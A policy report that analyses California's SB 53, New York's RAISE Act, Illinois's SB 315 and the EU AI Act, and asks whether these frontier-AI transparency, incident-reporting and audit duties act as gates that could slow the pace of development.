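# AI transparency laws and the pace of frontier development

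## What transparency laws are and what the pace of frontier AI means

AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government office how they test those models for danger, what the tests found, and when something has gone badly wrong. California passed the first such US law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties for general-purpose AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, describes the three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document a developer publishes on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

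None of these laws limits how capable a model may become, but people still disagree about whether they slow development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports critics' complaint that the law's requirements could burden developers and hold back innovation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, maintains that it does not impede the technology, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The dispute is hard to settle partly because people mean different things by pace, and partly because a law can apply at very different points in a model's life.

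The three states use the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take about four months. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which places most of its duties on these large developers.

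### How a frontier model comes to be

Work on a model begins with planning, when the developer settles on a design, collects data, and secures chips and electricity before starting the training run. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability in place before initial training began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. SB 53 has no such requirement, although a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold.

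Next, the developer trains the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and then shapes its behaviour through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer tests the result, including for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and may give it to outside evaluators. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so outsiders can test a model at length before any report on it is due.

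Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes without releasing them at all. Staff can use a model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so internal use may contribute more directly to the growth of capability than a launch does. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the full automation of AI research among the problems that California has yet to address (Ziosi et al., 2026; lead writer Scott Singer). The state laws regulate internal use lightly. Large developers must cover it in their frameworks and send the state periodic summaries of their risk assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 53 as a law about the deployment stage, which fits most of the law but not these duties.

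Release is the last stage, when the developer makes the model available to outsiders through an app, a programming interface or a download of the weights. A California developer must publish its transparency report by then. The report describes the new model and, for large developers, summarises the risk assessments. In practice the stages overlap. Developers keep changing a model after release, and a substantially modified version needs its own report.

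### Information duties and gates

A food manufacturer must print the sugar content on the packet before the food goes on sale, but it may sell the food however much sugar it contains. This requirement is an information duty, which a company meets by disclosing information and may then proceed regardless of what it disclosed.

By contrast, the maker of a new drug must submit its trial results to a regulator and may not sell the drug until the regulator approves it. This kind of rule is a gate, meaning that a company may not take a step until it has met a condition or an authority has agreed. SB 1047 also included a gate, since it would have required developers to build a shutdown capability before they started training.

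When a law requires a developer to publish a report before releasing a model but lets nobody refuse the release, the developer decides for itself when it has complied. SB 53 lets the developer publish its transparency report at the same time as the model. Writing the report takes some work, and a company that leaves it late might slip by a few days, but no official reviews it to decide whether the launch may go ahead. The duty to publish would become a gate if an official could reject the report and so hold up the release.

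New York's law is harder to classify. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This made deployment conditional on the level of risk, even if the developer would have made the first judgement. The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the old article with duties to publish and report. It still bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons, though the filing requirement resembles a licence when read alone. The developer must also pay its share of the supervising office's costs. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives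 the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a similar filing rule.

These filing rules are much more like food labeling than drug approval, because the developer can meet the requirement on its own and the listed items have nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. This distinction could become less clear later, because New York's office prescribes the form of the statement and may ask for more than the listed items.

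One provision of SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some level of danger without certain safeguards, the law makes that promise binding. But the company can rewrite the promise, so the strength of the restriction depends on the company.

### Three meanings of pace

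For the question of whether transparency laws slow frontier development, "pace" means how fast the capability of the best existing models rises, whether or not the public can use them. People also use the word to mean how often developers release new models, or how soon a product reaches customers in a particular market, such as the EU.

A rule can change when customers get a model, how often developers release models, or how capable the best models are, without changing all three. Suppose a legal review leads a developer to hold a finished model back from European customers for three months. Customers elsewhere still get it on the original date, the number of releases that year stays the same, and the developer's researchers have been working with the model all along. Or suppose a company finds it tiresome to write a report for each substantially modified version, so it saves up its improvements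 for two large releases a year instead of five small ones. Releases become less frequent, but the best model inside the company is as good as it would have been anyway. A rule that made developers wait before starting a training run would slow capability first and releases only some months later.

Release and capability development are not completely separate. Sales help pay for the next training run, and customers find faults that testers missed, so a long enough delay in release would eventually slow capability development, though a few weeks probably would not. The threshold will differ between a company with large cash reserves and one that depends on its next launch to raise money.

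Outsiders judge the frontier mostly by released models, because those are the ones they can test. A law that only delayed releases would therefore look like a slowdown in development on a public chart of benchmark scores. Large developers send California summaries of internal-use risk that might correct this impression, but SB 53 exempts the summaries from the state's public records law, so state officials may know things about unreleased models that the public does not.

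### How the laws came about

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and size when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and asked for rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill, but Wiener announced that July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he had expanded SB 53 to include its "trust, but verify" principle. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE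 Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after a federal executive order against state AI laws. She had already agreed changes with the legislature because she thought the bill imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied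 since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The "trust but verify" principle responds to a dilemma that Ziosi and colleagues describe. If legislators act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, co-led the governor's working group and has since moved to Anthropic, so this account comes from people close to the approach. It is consistent with the statute, though. The legislature's findings in SB 53 mention transparency, accountability, public trust and early warning of serious risks, but not slowing development as an aim. These findings establish the law's purpose, though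 it could easily have effects that legislators did not intend. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues add in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

### Who is covered

The state laws apply to developers that meet certain thresholds and do not list companies by name. Each developer has to determine whether the laws cover it, and Kumayama and colleagues advise companies to start there. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as subject to the Illinois law. *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (Deschamps Marquis, 2026) gives GPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of the models New York's law targets, which adds Google to these two companies. Since the thresholds are the same, all three should also be large frontier developers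 in California.

Coverage of other companies is less certain. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are far above the revenue threshold, so each is covered if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders often cannot check how much computation a model used, because companies do not have to publish it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

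The revenue test also leaves some well-funded companies with fewer obligations. Before its amendment, the RAISE Act would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power, regardless of their revenue. Under the present thresholds, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue is an ordinary frontier developer. It does not have to publish a safety framework, or a transparency report if it never releases a model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents (the four kinds of serious event listed in SB 53), and it could not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

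As of November 2026, only California's law and the EU's duties are in force. The EU's rules are broader in scope than the state laws. They apply to providers of general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the providers are based, and add duties for models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

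## Four views of what these laws do to the pace

People disagree about whether these laws leave the pace of frontier development unchanged, slow it indirectly, slow it by burdening developers, or speed it up. They usually talk about "innovation" or "safety" rather than pace, so identifying a person's view takes some interpretation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made statements that support more than one view.

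### The laws leave the pace alone

SB 53 gives no official the power to refuse a release, so a developer can comply without slowing its training. While the bill was still in the legislature, a California State Assembly committee noted that it would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models but, unlike SB 1047, would not require them to keep that ability. The committee called the provision "a disclosure requirement only". Late amendments softened the bill further. They narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a later Assembly analysis.

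The leading companies also did much of this work before any law required it. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, praising the choice of disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did. Anthropic had its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and published system cards describing what each model could and could not do. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices "while vigorously competing at the frontier". If companies were already writing these documents while racing, a law that requires the documents should slow them only a little.

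Newsom's own account is less specific. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote about balancing innovation with public safety but did not mention pace. In a press release from the same day, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), he said that the state could protect its communities while the AI industry "continues to thrive". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 for its "measure of legislative restraint", according to *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition* (AI News).

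Others read the law the same way but consider that a weakness. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes the fullest argument, objecting that companies have to describe their precautions but not prove that they work. SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe any tests or forbid the release of a model that fails the developer's own tests. The paper argues that such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl, though it would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". The paper adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. A shorter companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, describes the result as mere "disclosure of intentions".

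These criticisms are about safety. The conclusion about pace is an inference that laws unable to stop dangerous models will also do little to slow the development of safe ones. The essay also does not address SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks.

The legislators behind the three state laws don't seem to count on those laws to set the pace either. In September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, asked the frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. They called coordinated pacing "likely the only" means of preventing a catastrophe from the race to build more capable systems. Wiener was one of the five signatories. They did not say that their laws had failed, and they wanted governments to keep acting. But they would have had less reason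 to ask the companies for an agreement if they had expected disclosure to slow frontier development.

Advocates of binding limits want the government to be able to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would give the federal government this power. The draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Anthropic has moved in this direction since endorsing SB 53. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, on the aim of a draft bill it had circulated. Cimino said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent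 evaluator's assessment would have to support the request. thezvi still found the terms unacceptable, partly because the draft would displace state laws without a strong enough federal standard in return.

If the laws don't affect the pace, the best models should keep improving along the earlier trend, and developers should train and launch models on the same schedule as they would have without the laws. A documented case of a developer postponing a training run because of a duty the laws impose would be evidence against this view.

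### The laws are an indirect brake

Published promises and test results give people outside a company something to act on. The Stanford Law School essay sets out this theory before rejecting it for frontier AI. Under this theory, investors and customers leave companies whose disclosures look bad, shareholders and the public demand reform, and companies comply to protect their reputations even when the state rarely enforces the law. Legislators have relied on the same theory in securities regulation, environmental law and consumer protection.

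These laws can also slow a release by holding a developer to its own promises. Suppose a company states in its framework that it will not release a model capable of carrying out serious cyberattacks until certain safeguards are in place, and tests then show that its new model has this capability. Without a law, the company could quietly drop the promise because a rival was about to launch. Anthropic warned in its endorsement of SB 53 that laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Under SB 53, the company has to change its framework openly or risk a penalty. An employee might report the breach, and a plaintiff in some other lawsuit might quote the promise. If these consequences would hurt the company more than a delay, it will postpone the release.

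A wait of this kind would mostly delay the release, unless the promise also covered training or internal use, as some promises do. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop "the development or deployment" of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that its Preparedness Framework required this. If OpenAI keeps that commitment in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could in principle enforce it.

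Legislators may act on disclosures too. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" of US policy, and they expect it to produce evidence for later rules. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes what OpenAI calls reverse federalism, in which states pass similar laws until Congress can turn them into a national standard. In Lehane's account, California supplied the core disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification. If Congress then added a gate, the state disclosure laws would have slowed development indirectly, perhaps years after they took effect.

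The people who describe these mechanisms mostly want safer conduct and better-informed policy, so a slower frontier would be a side effect.

On this view, little should happen on the day a law takes effect. Delays should come later and one at a time, mainly for models with worrying test results, and each should be traceable to a promise in the developer's framework, a lawsuit, an employee's report or an investor's demand. The view is hard to refute early because its supporters can always say that outsiders need more time. Good evidence for it would be a record showing that a developer changed its plans because of something it had published or would soon have to publish.

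### The laws are a burden that slows innovation

OpenAI made this case to Newsom seven weeks before he signed SB 53. In a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models for national security risks. It objected to doing similar work again under slightly different state rules. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety", though neither the letter nor the post names SB 53.

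Lehane also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 law, requires public agencies to study and disclose a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents can sue over a study they consider inadequate. OpenAI blames the act for making housing dramatically harder to build in California. The comparison is partly fair, because CEQA mainly requires agencies to disclose information and has still caused delays. But CEQA applies to projects that already need an agency's approval, and private parties can enforce it. SB 53 has no approval step and gives injured people no right to sue under it.

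Lehane also expected Chinese companies to ignore US state laws and to benefit when those laws held back their American competitors. President Trump similarly said that without a single federal standard, China would "easily catch us in the AI race", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on his executive order against state AI laws. The fact sheet cites more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and calls them a patchwork of "rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements". Most of those bills never became law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that favours a national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and 131 enactments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

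The Trump administration has directly opposed one disclosure bill, Utah's HB 286. The bill used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have imposed child protection duties and given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. It is unclear from those words whether the administration thought the bill would slow frontier models or objected to something else in it.

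In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, as saying that teams, technology, internal policies and review committees all "slow down development". He was talking about OpenAI's proposed additions to SB 53, such as monitoring models during training and stricter cybersecurity, which would demand much more than disclosure.

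Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, emphasizes the differences between state laws. At a panel in December 2026, he said that states might define AI products differently and that smaller businesses would bear particularly heavy costs, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some services might withdraw from a state. His argument is mainly about how AI reaches customers. CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 has the same focus, because most of the sum is extra tax revenue from faster adoption.

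If the burden view is right, the costs should start as soon as the duties do and fall on harmless models as well as dangerous ones. They should grow with each state that words its rules differently, and shrink if Congress replaces those rules with one standard. We should also expect American developers to lose ground to Chinese ones. The argument about small companies doesn't fit the three state laws well, because they place most duties on large developers and share their main definitions. It is more persuasive as a warning about what other states might pass.

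OpenAI itself now holds a narrower version. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but by September 2026 Lehane was listing SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the company had supported. In his July post on reverse federalism, he had still warned that a patchwork of regulations would slow the building of AI infrastructure in democratic countries.

### The laws speed development up

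One possible argument is that the laws give leading developers public legitimacy and legal certainty, which attract customers and capital for further training, while rivals learn what is possible from the published documents. None of the officials, companies or critics named so far makes this argument in full, though several hold parts of it.

Newsom and OpenAI come closest to the legitimacy argument. Newsom said in his office's press release that SB 53 "builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves". OpenAI's Lehane wrote that strong safeguards are "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". He was referring to national rules, however, and said in the same post that safety should come before capability growth. On legal certainty, Schruers wants a single standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, which the state laws do not provide by themselves.

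Two further claims concern competition. Anthropic expected SB 53 to create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", so companies would not fall behind by being open. Kimura thought OpenAI's proposed additions could build a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Neither said capability would grow faster as a result, and a moat could slow development by protecting the leaders from competition. Nobody quoted here makes the claim about informing rivals.

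The acceleration view implies that capability should grow faster than the earlier trend after the laws take effect. If the laws mainly protect established companies, those companies should extend their lead over newcomers, but if the disclosures mainly inform rivals, the companies behind should catch up. Faster growth alone would not be good evidence for the view, because more computing power or better training methods could also cause it.

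### Where the views part

The brake and burden views both predict slower development but differ on which models the laws delay. The burden view predicts delays for every covered model, while the brake view predicts them mostly for models with alarming test results or developers that broke their promises. The no-effect and brake views make nearly the same predictions for the first months and differ only later. Six questions help decide among the four views.

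1. Does any of the legal texts contain a gate? If so, a regulator could hold up a model directly. If not, any slowing has to come from the cost of compliance or from how people respond to the disclosures.
2. Do breaches cost enough to matter? A penalty acts as a brake only if it outweighs what the developer gains by going ahead. The burden view depends more on the cost of complying, in money and in researchers' time.
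3. Do a developer's promises bind it, given that it can rewrite them?
4. Do outsiders act on what developers disclose? The brake view needs employees, state officials, investors, insurers, customers or courts to respond strongly enough to change a developer's plans.
5. Does disclosure lead to stricter rules? Legislators might use the evidence to justify a gate, or they might decide that disclosure is enough and leave the matter there.
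6. What do release dates and capability measures show? A break in the trend would be a problem for the no-effect view, if nothing else explained it. An unbroken trend would be harder to interpret, since a small brake and a small acceleration could cancel each other out.

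## What California, New York and Illinois require of developers

The three state laws currently give no official the power to block, delay or attach conditions to the training or release of a frontier model. A bad audit result in Illinois does not stop a developer from training or releasing a model either.

### The duties in SB 53

Most of a California developer's duties are in a single section of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

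1. building national and international standards, and the industry's agreed best practices, into the framework
2. setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards according to the results
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
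5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and judging when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry out these processes
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

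The company must describe its approach to each subject but largely decides the content itself. For example, it must explain how it uses outside evaluators, but no clause requires it to hire one for any particular model. It must also explain its danger thresholds, which it may set high. In an AEI report, John Bailey defends mandated transparency as a starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten subjects.

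SB 53's transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" a release. Every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Someone who knows the model could probably write that in an afternoon. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The testing behind those summaries can take much longer than writing them, but SB 53 sets no minimum testing period. A company may include all the required information in a system card it would have published anyway.

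The developer also has some control over how often it must report, because its framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company that updates its models every few weeks could produce fewer reports by setting a high threshold, provided it publishes its method and follows it.

Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. These are due every three months, but a company may set another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. The duty covers whatever assessments the company has made, and the section sets no minimum number. A company that never assessed risk from internal use could still violate the law, because its framework must describe how it assesses that risk and it must comply with its framework.

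SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about following their frameworks. It applies outside the required documents too, so a statement in a blog post or interview could violate it. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. A developer that said in good faith that a model was safe, based on its evaluation team's reasonable conclusion, would therefore not be in breach just because the model later proved dangerous.

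Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Redactions don't need prior approval, so they need not delay a launch.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review developers' reports and may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027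 it must also publish an anonymized yearly summary. The act gives the office no express power to inspect a developer, demand further information or order a change to a model.

### Testing SB 53 for a gate

Suppose a company with several billion dollars in revenue, and some frontier models already on the market, decides to build a much larger one.

During planning, a developer designs the model, gathers data and reserves chips. The developer already needs a framework because of its earlier models, but it does not have to mention the new project in the framework or notify the state, and officials have no role at this stage.

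The company then starts training. A newcomer would become a frontier developer at this point, but it would need no permission and face no waiting period. A large newcomer without a framework would be breaking the law, and the attorney general could sue it for a civil penalty. But SB 53 doesn't provide for an order to halt the run, and state officials might not know about the run because developers don't have to report the start of training.

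Once the model works, the company's researchers begin using it to write code for the next one. The law's closest thing to a check on this use is a requirement that the company's framework describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively. The company conducts that review itself. The Office of Emergency Services may receive a summary up to three months later, or later still under another schedule, after the researchers have already been using the model for weeks. Officials who find the summary alarming can pass on their concerns, but the law does not authorise them to restrict the model's use.

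SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report meets this requirement even if the test results are alarming, and the state doesn't receive a draft in advance. Under SB 53, only the company's own framework could forbid the launch.

SB 53 requires the company to report critical safety incidents after release, but it provides no power to recall the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, contains two provisions that SB 53 lacks. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, according to the National Law Review. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm.

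SB 53 does not, however, limit remedies under other laws, and the New York and Illinois acts have similar clauses. A court might therefore order a developer to stop an activity under consumer protection law, for example. The court's power to do so would come from that law, which would apply whether or not the developer had published a framework.

The only direct delay SB 53 can cause to a release is the time a company needs to prepare its documents and do the testing it has promised.

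### New York's office and its filing rule

The amended RAISE Act (New York State Legislature, *S. 8828*) copies most of SB 53 word for word, including the ten framework subjects, the transparency report, the redaction rules and the ban on false statements. It differs mainly by giving officials more information sooner and setting up a permanent office to read it.

Developers in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. They must also send summaries of internal-use risk every three months unless the state agrees to a different schedule, whereas developers in California can set the schedule themselves. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current state guidance specifies quarterly deadlines. New York officials can therefore require a summary by a certain date, but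 the act does not let them make a company stop using the model until the summary arrives.

The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must renew their disclosure statements with DIGIT every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model's ownership changes. DIGIT publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

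This filing rule is the closest thing in the current New York law to a precondition for frontier development. It covers development as well as deployment, so a large company starting its first frontier run in New York would need the statement in place when the run began.

Even so, the rule is a weak restraint on development. The act does not provide for the office to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, and it names no power to withdraw one. The section sets a daily fine for operating without a statement but does not mention an order to stop. The rule also applies only to activity wholly or partly in New York, so a company that missed the deadline could keep training in another state. A dispute over a statement might interrupt service to New Yorkers without slowing development of the best models.

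New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The state may act against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to say how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The same article describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The attorney general has also set up a unit to lead enforcement of the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). New York will therefore have more people examining frameworks than SB 53 provides for in California. An unfavourable review by the centre has no legal effect under the act, but it might lead the attorney general to investigate.

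DIGIT can also write rules. The act allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to provide more information after an incident or to send their frameworks directly to the office. A rule requiring developers to submit a report 30 days before a launch would create a waiting period, even though nobody could refuse the launch. Developers could argue that such a rule exceeded the act, which lets them publish their transparency reports at the moment of release. Still, this seems the most likely way for New York to delay launches without a new statute.

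### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois has the same framework, transparency report and ban on false statements. It also has New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and nearly the same filing rule, under which developers renew a statement every year. The Illinois General Assembly's final text sets a 2028 start only for the framework and the audit, so the other requirements start in 2027. The National Law Review's overview instead gives 2028 as the start for transparency and incident reports.

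Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third party every year to carry out the audit. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

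The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read the materials on company premises and restricting note-taking. The auditor then writes a report that states whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls. The report also covers the audit's methods and the auditor's conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

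The auditor checks whether the company published what it had to publish, told the truth about it and followed its own framework. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to judge whether the framework is strict enough. A company might therefore fail for falling slightly short of a demanding framework when it could have passed every year by following a lax one.

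An auditor who finds deviations records them and may recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. The act does not require the company to withdraw a model, suspend training or postpone its next release until it has fixed the problem. It penalises a company for not having an audit, but not for an unfavourable audit in itself.

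The auditor's signed findings could still be useful evidence for the attorney general in court, because a developer's failure to comply with its own framework is a separate violation. But the result would be a civil penalty months after the event. The timetable also makes the audit a poor tool for stopping a launch. The company must hire an auditor every year, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the 30 days for publication start only when the company receives the report. A developer could train and release several models between audits.

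Illinois lets a developer comply with its act by following a federal standard that the state has designated, as long as that standard requires equivalent audits and incident reports. California and New York allow such substitution only for incident reporting. If Congress adopted a suitable standard, the Illinois audit might therefore add little to a company's costs of complying with federal law.

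The table lists the main duties in the final texts, with their timing, their recipients and any power they give someone to stop a model.

| Duty | Timing | Recipient | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | California: in force since January 2026. New York: from January 2027. Illinois: from January 2028. | The public | None |
| Transparency report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | None |
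| Summary of internal-use risk (large developers) | Every three months, or another schedule; New York and Illinois must agree to the change | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: DIGIT. Illinois: Emergency Management Agency. | None |
| Critical safety incident report | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours. All three: 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. | The same state offices, plus the attorney general in Illinois; a suitable authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour alert | None |
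| Disclosure statement and fee (large developers, New York and Illinois) | On file before the company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | New York: DIGIT. Illinois: Emergency Management Agency. | A ban on operating in the state without a filing, backed by daily fines; no stated power to reject a filing because of a model's risk |
| Independent audit (large developers, Illinois) | Every year from 2028; publication within 30 days of receiving the report | The public, the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general | None, whatever the auditor finds |

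### The bar that New York removed

New York's bill of June 2025 would have worked very differently. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Legislature, 2025) would have banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's model in specified ways, such as helping to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Large developers would also have had to put appropriate safeguards in place against that risk before deploying any frontier model.

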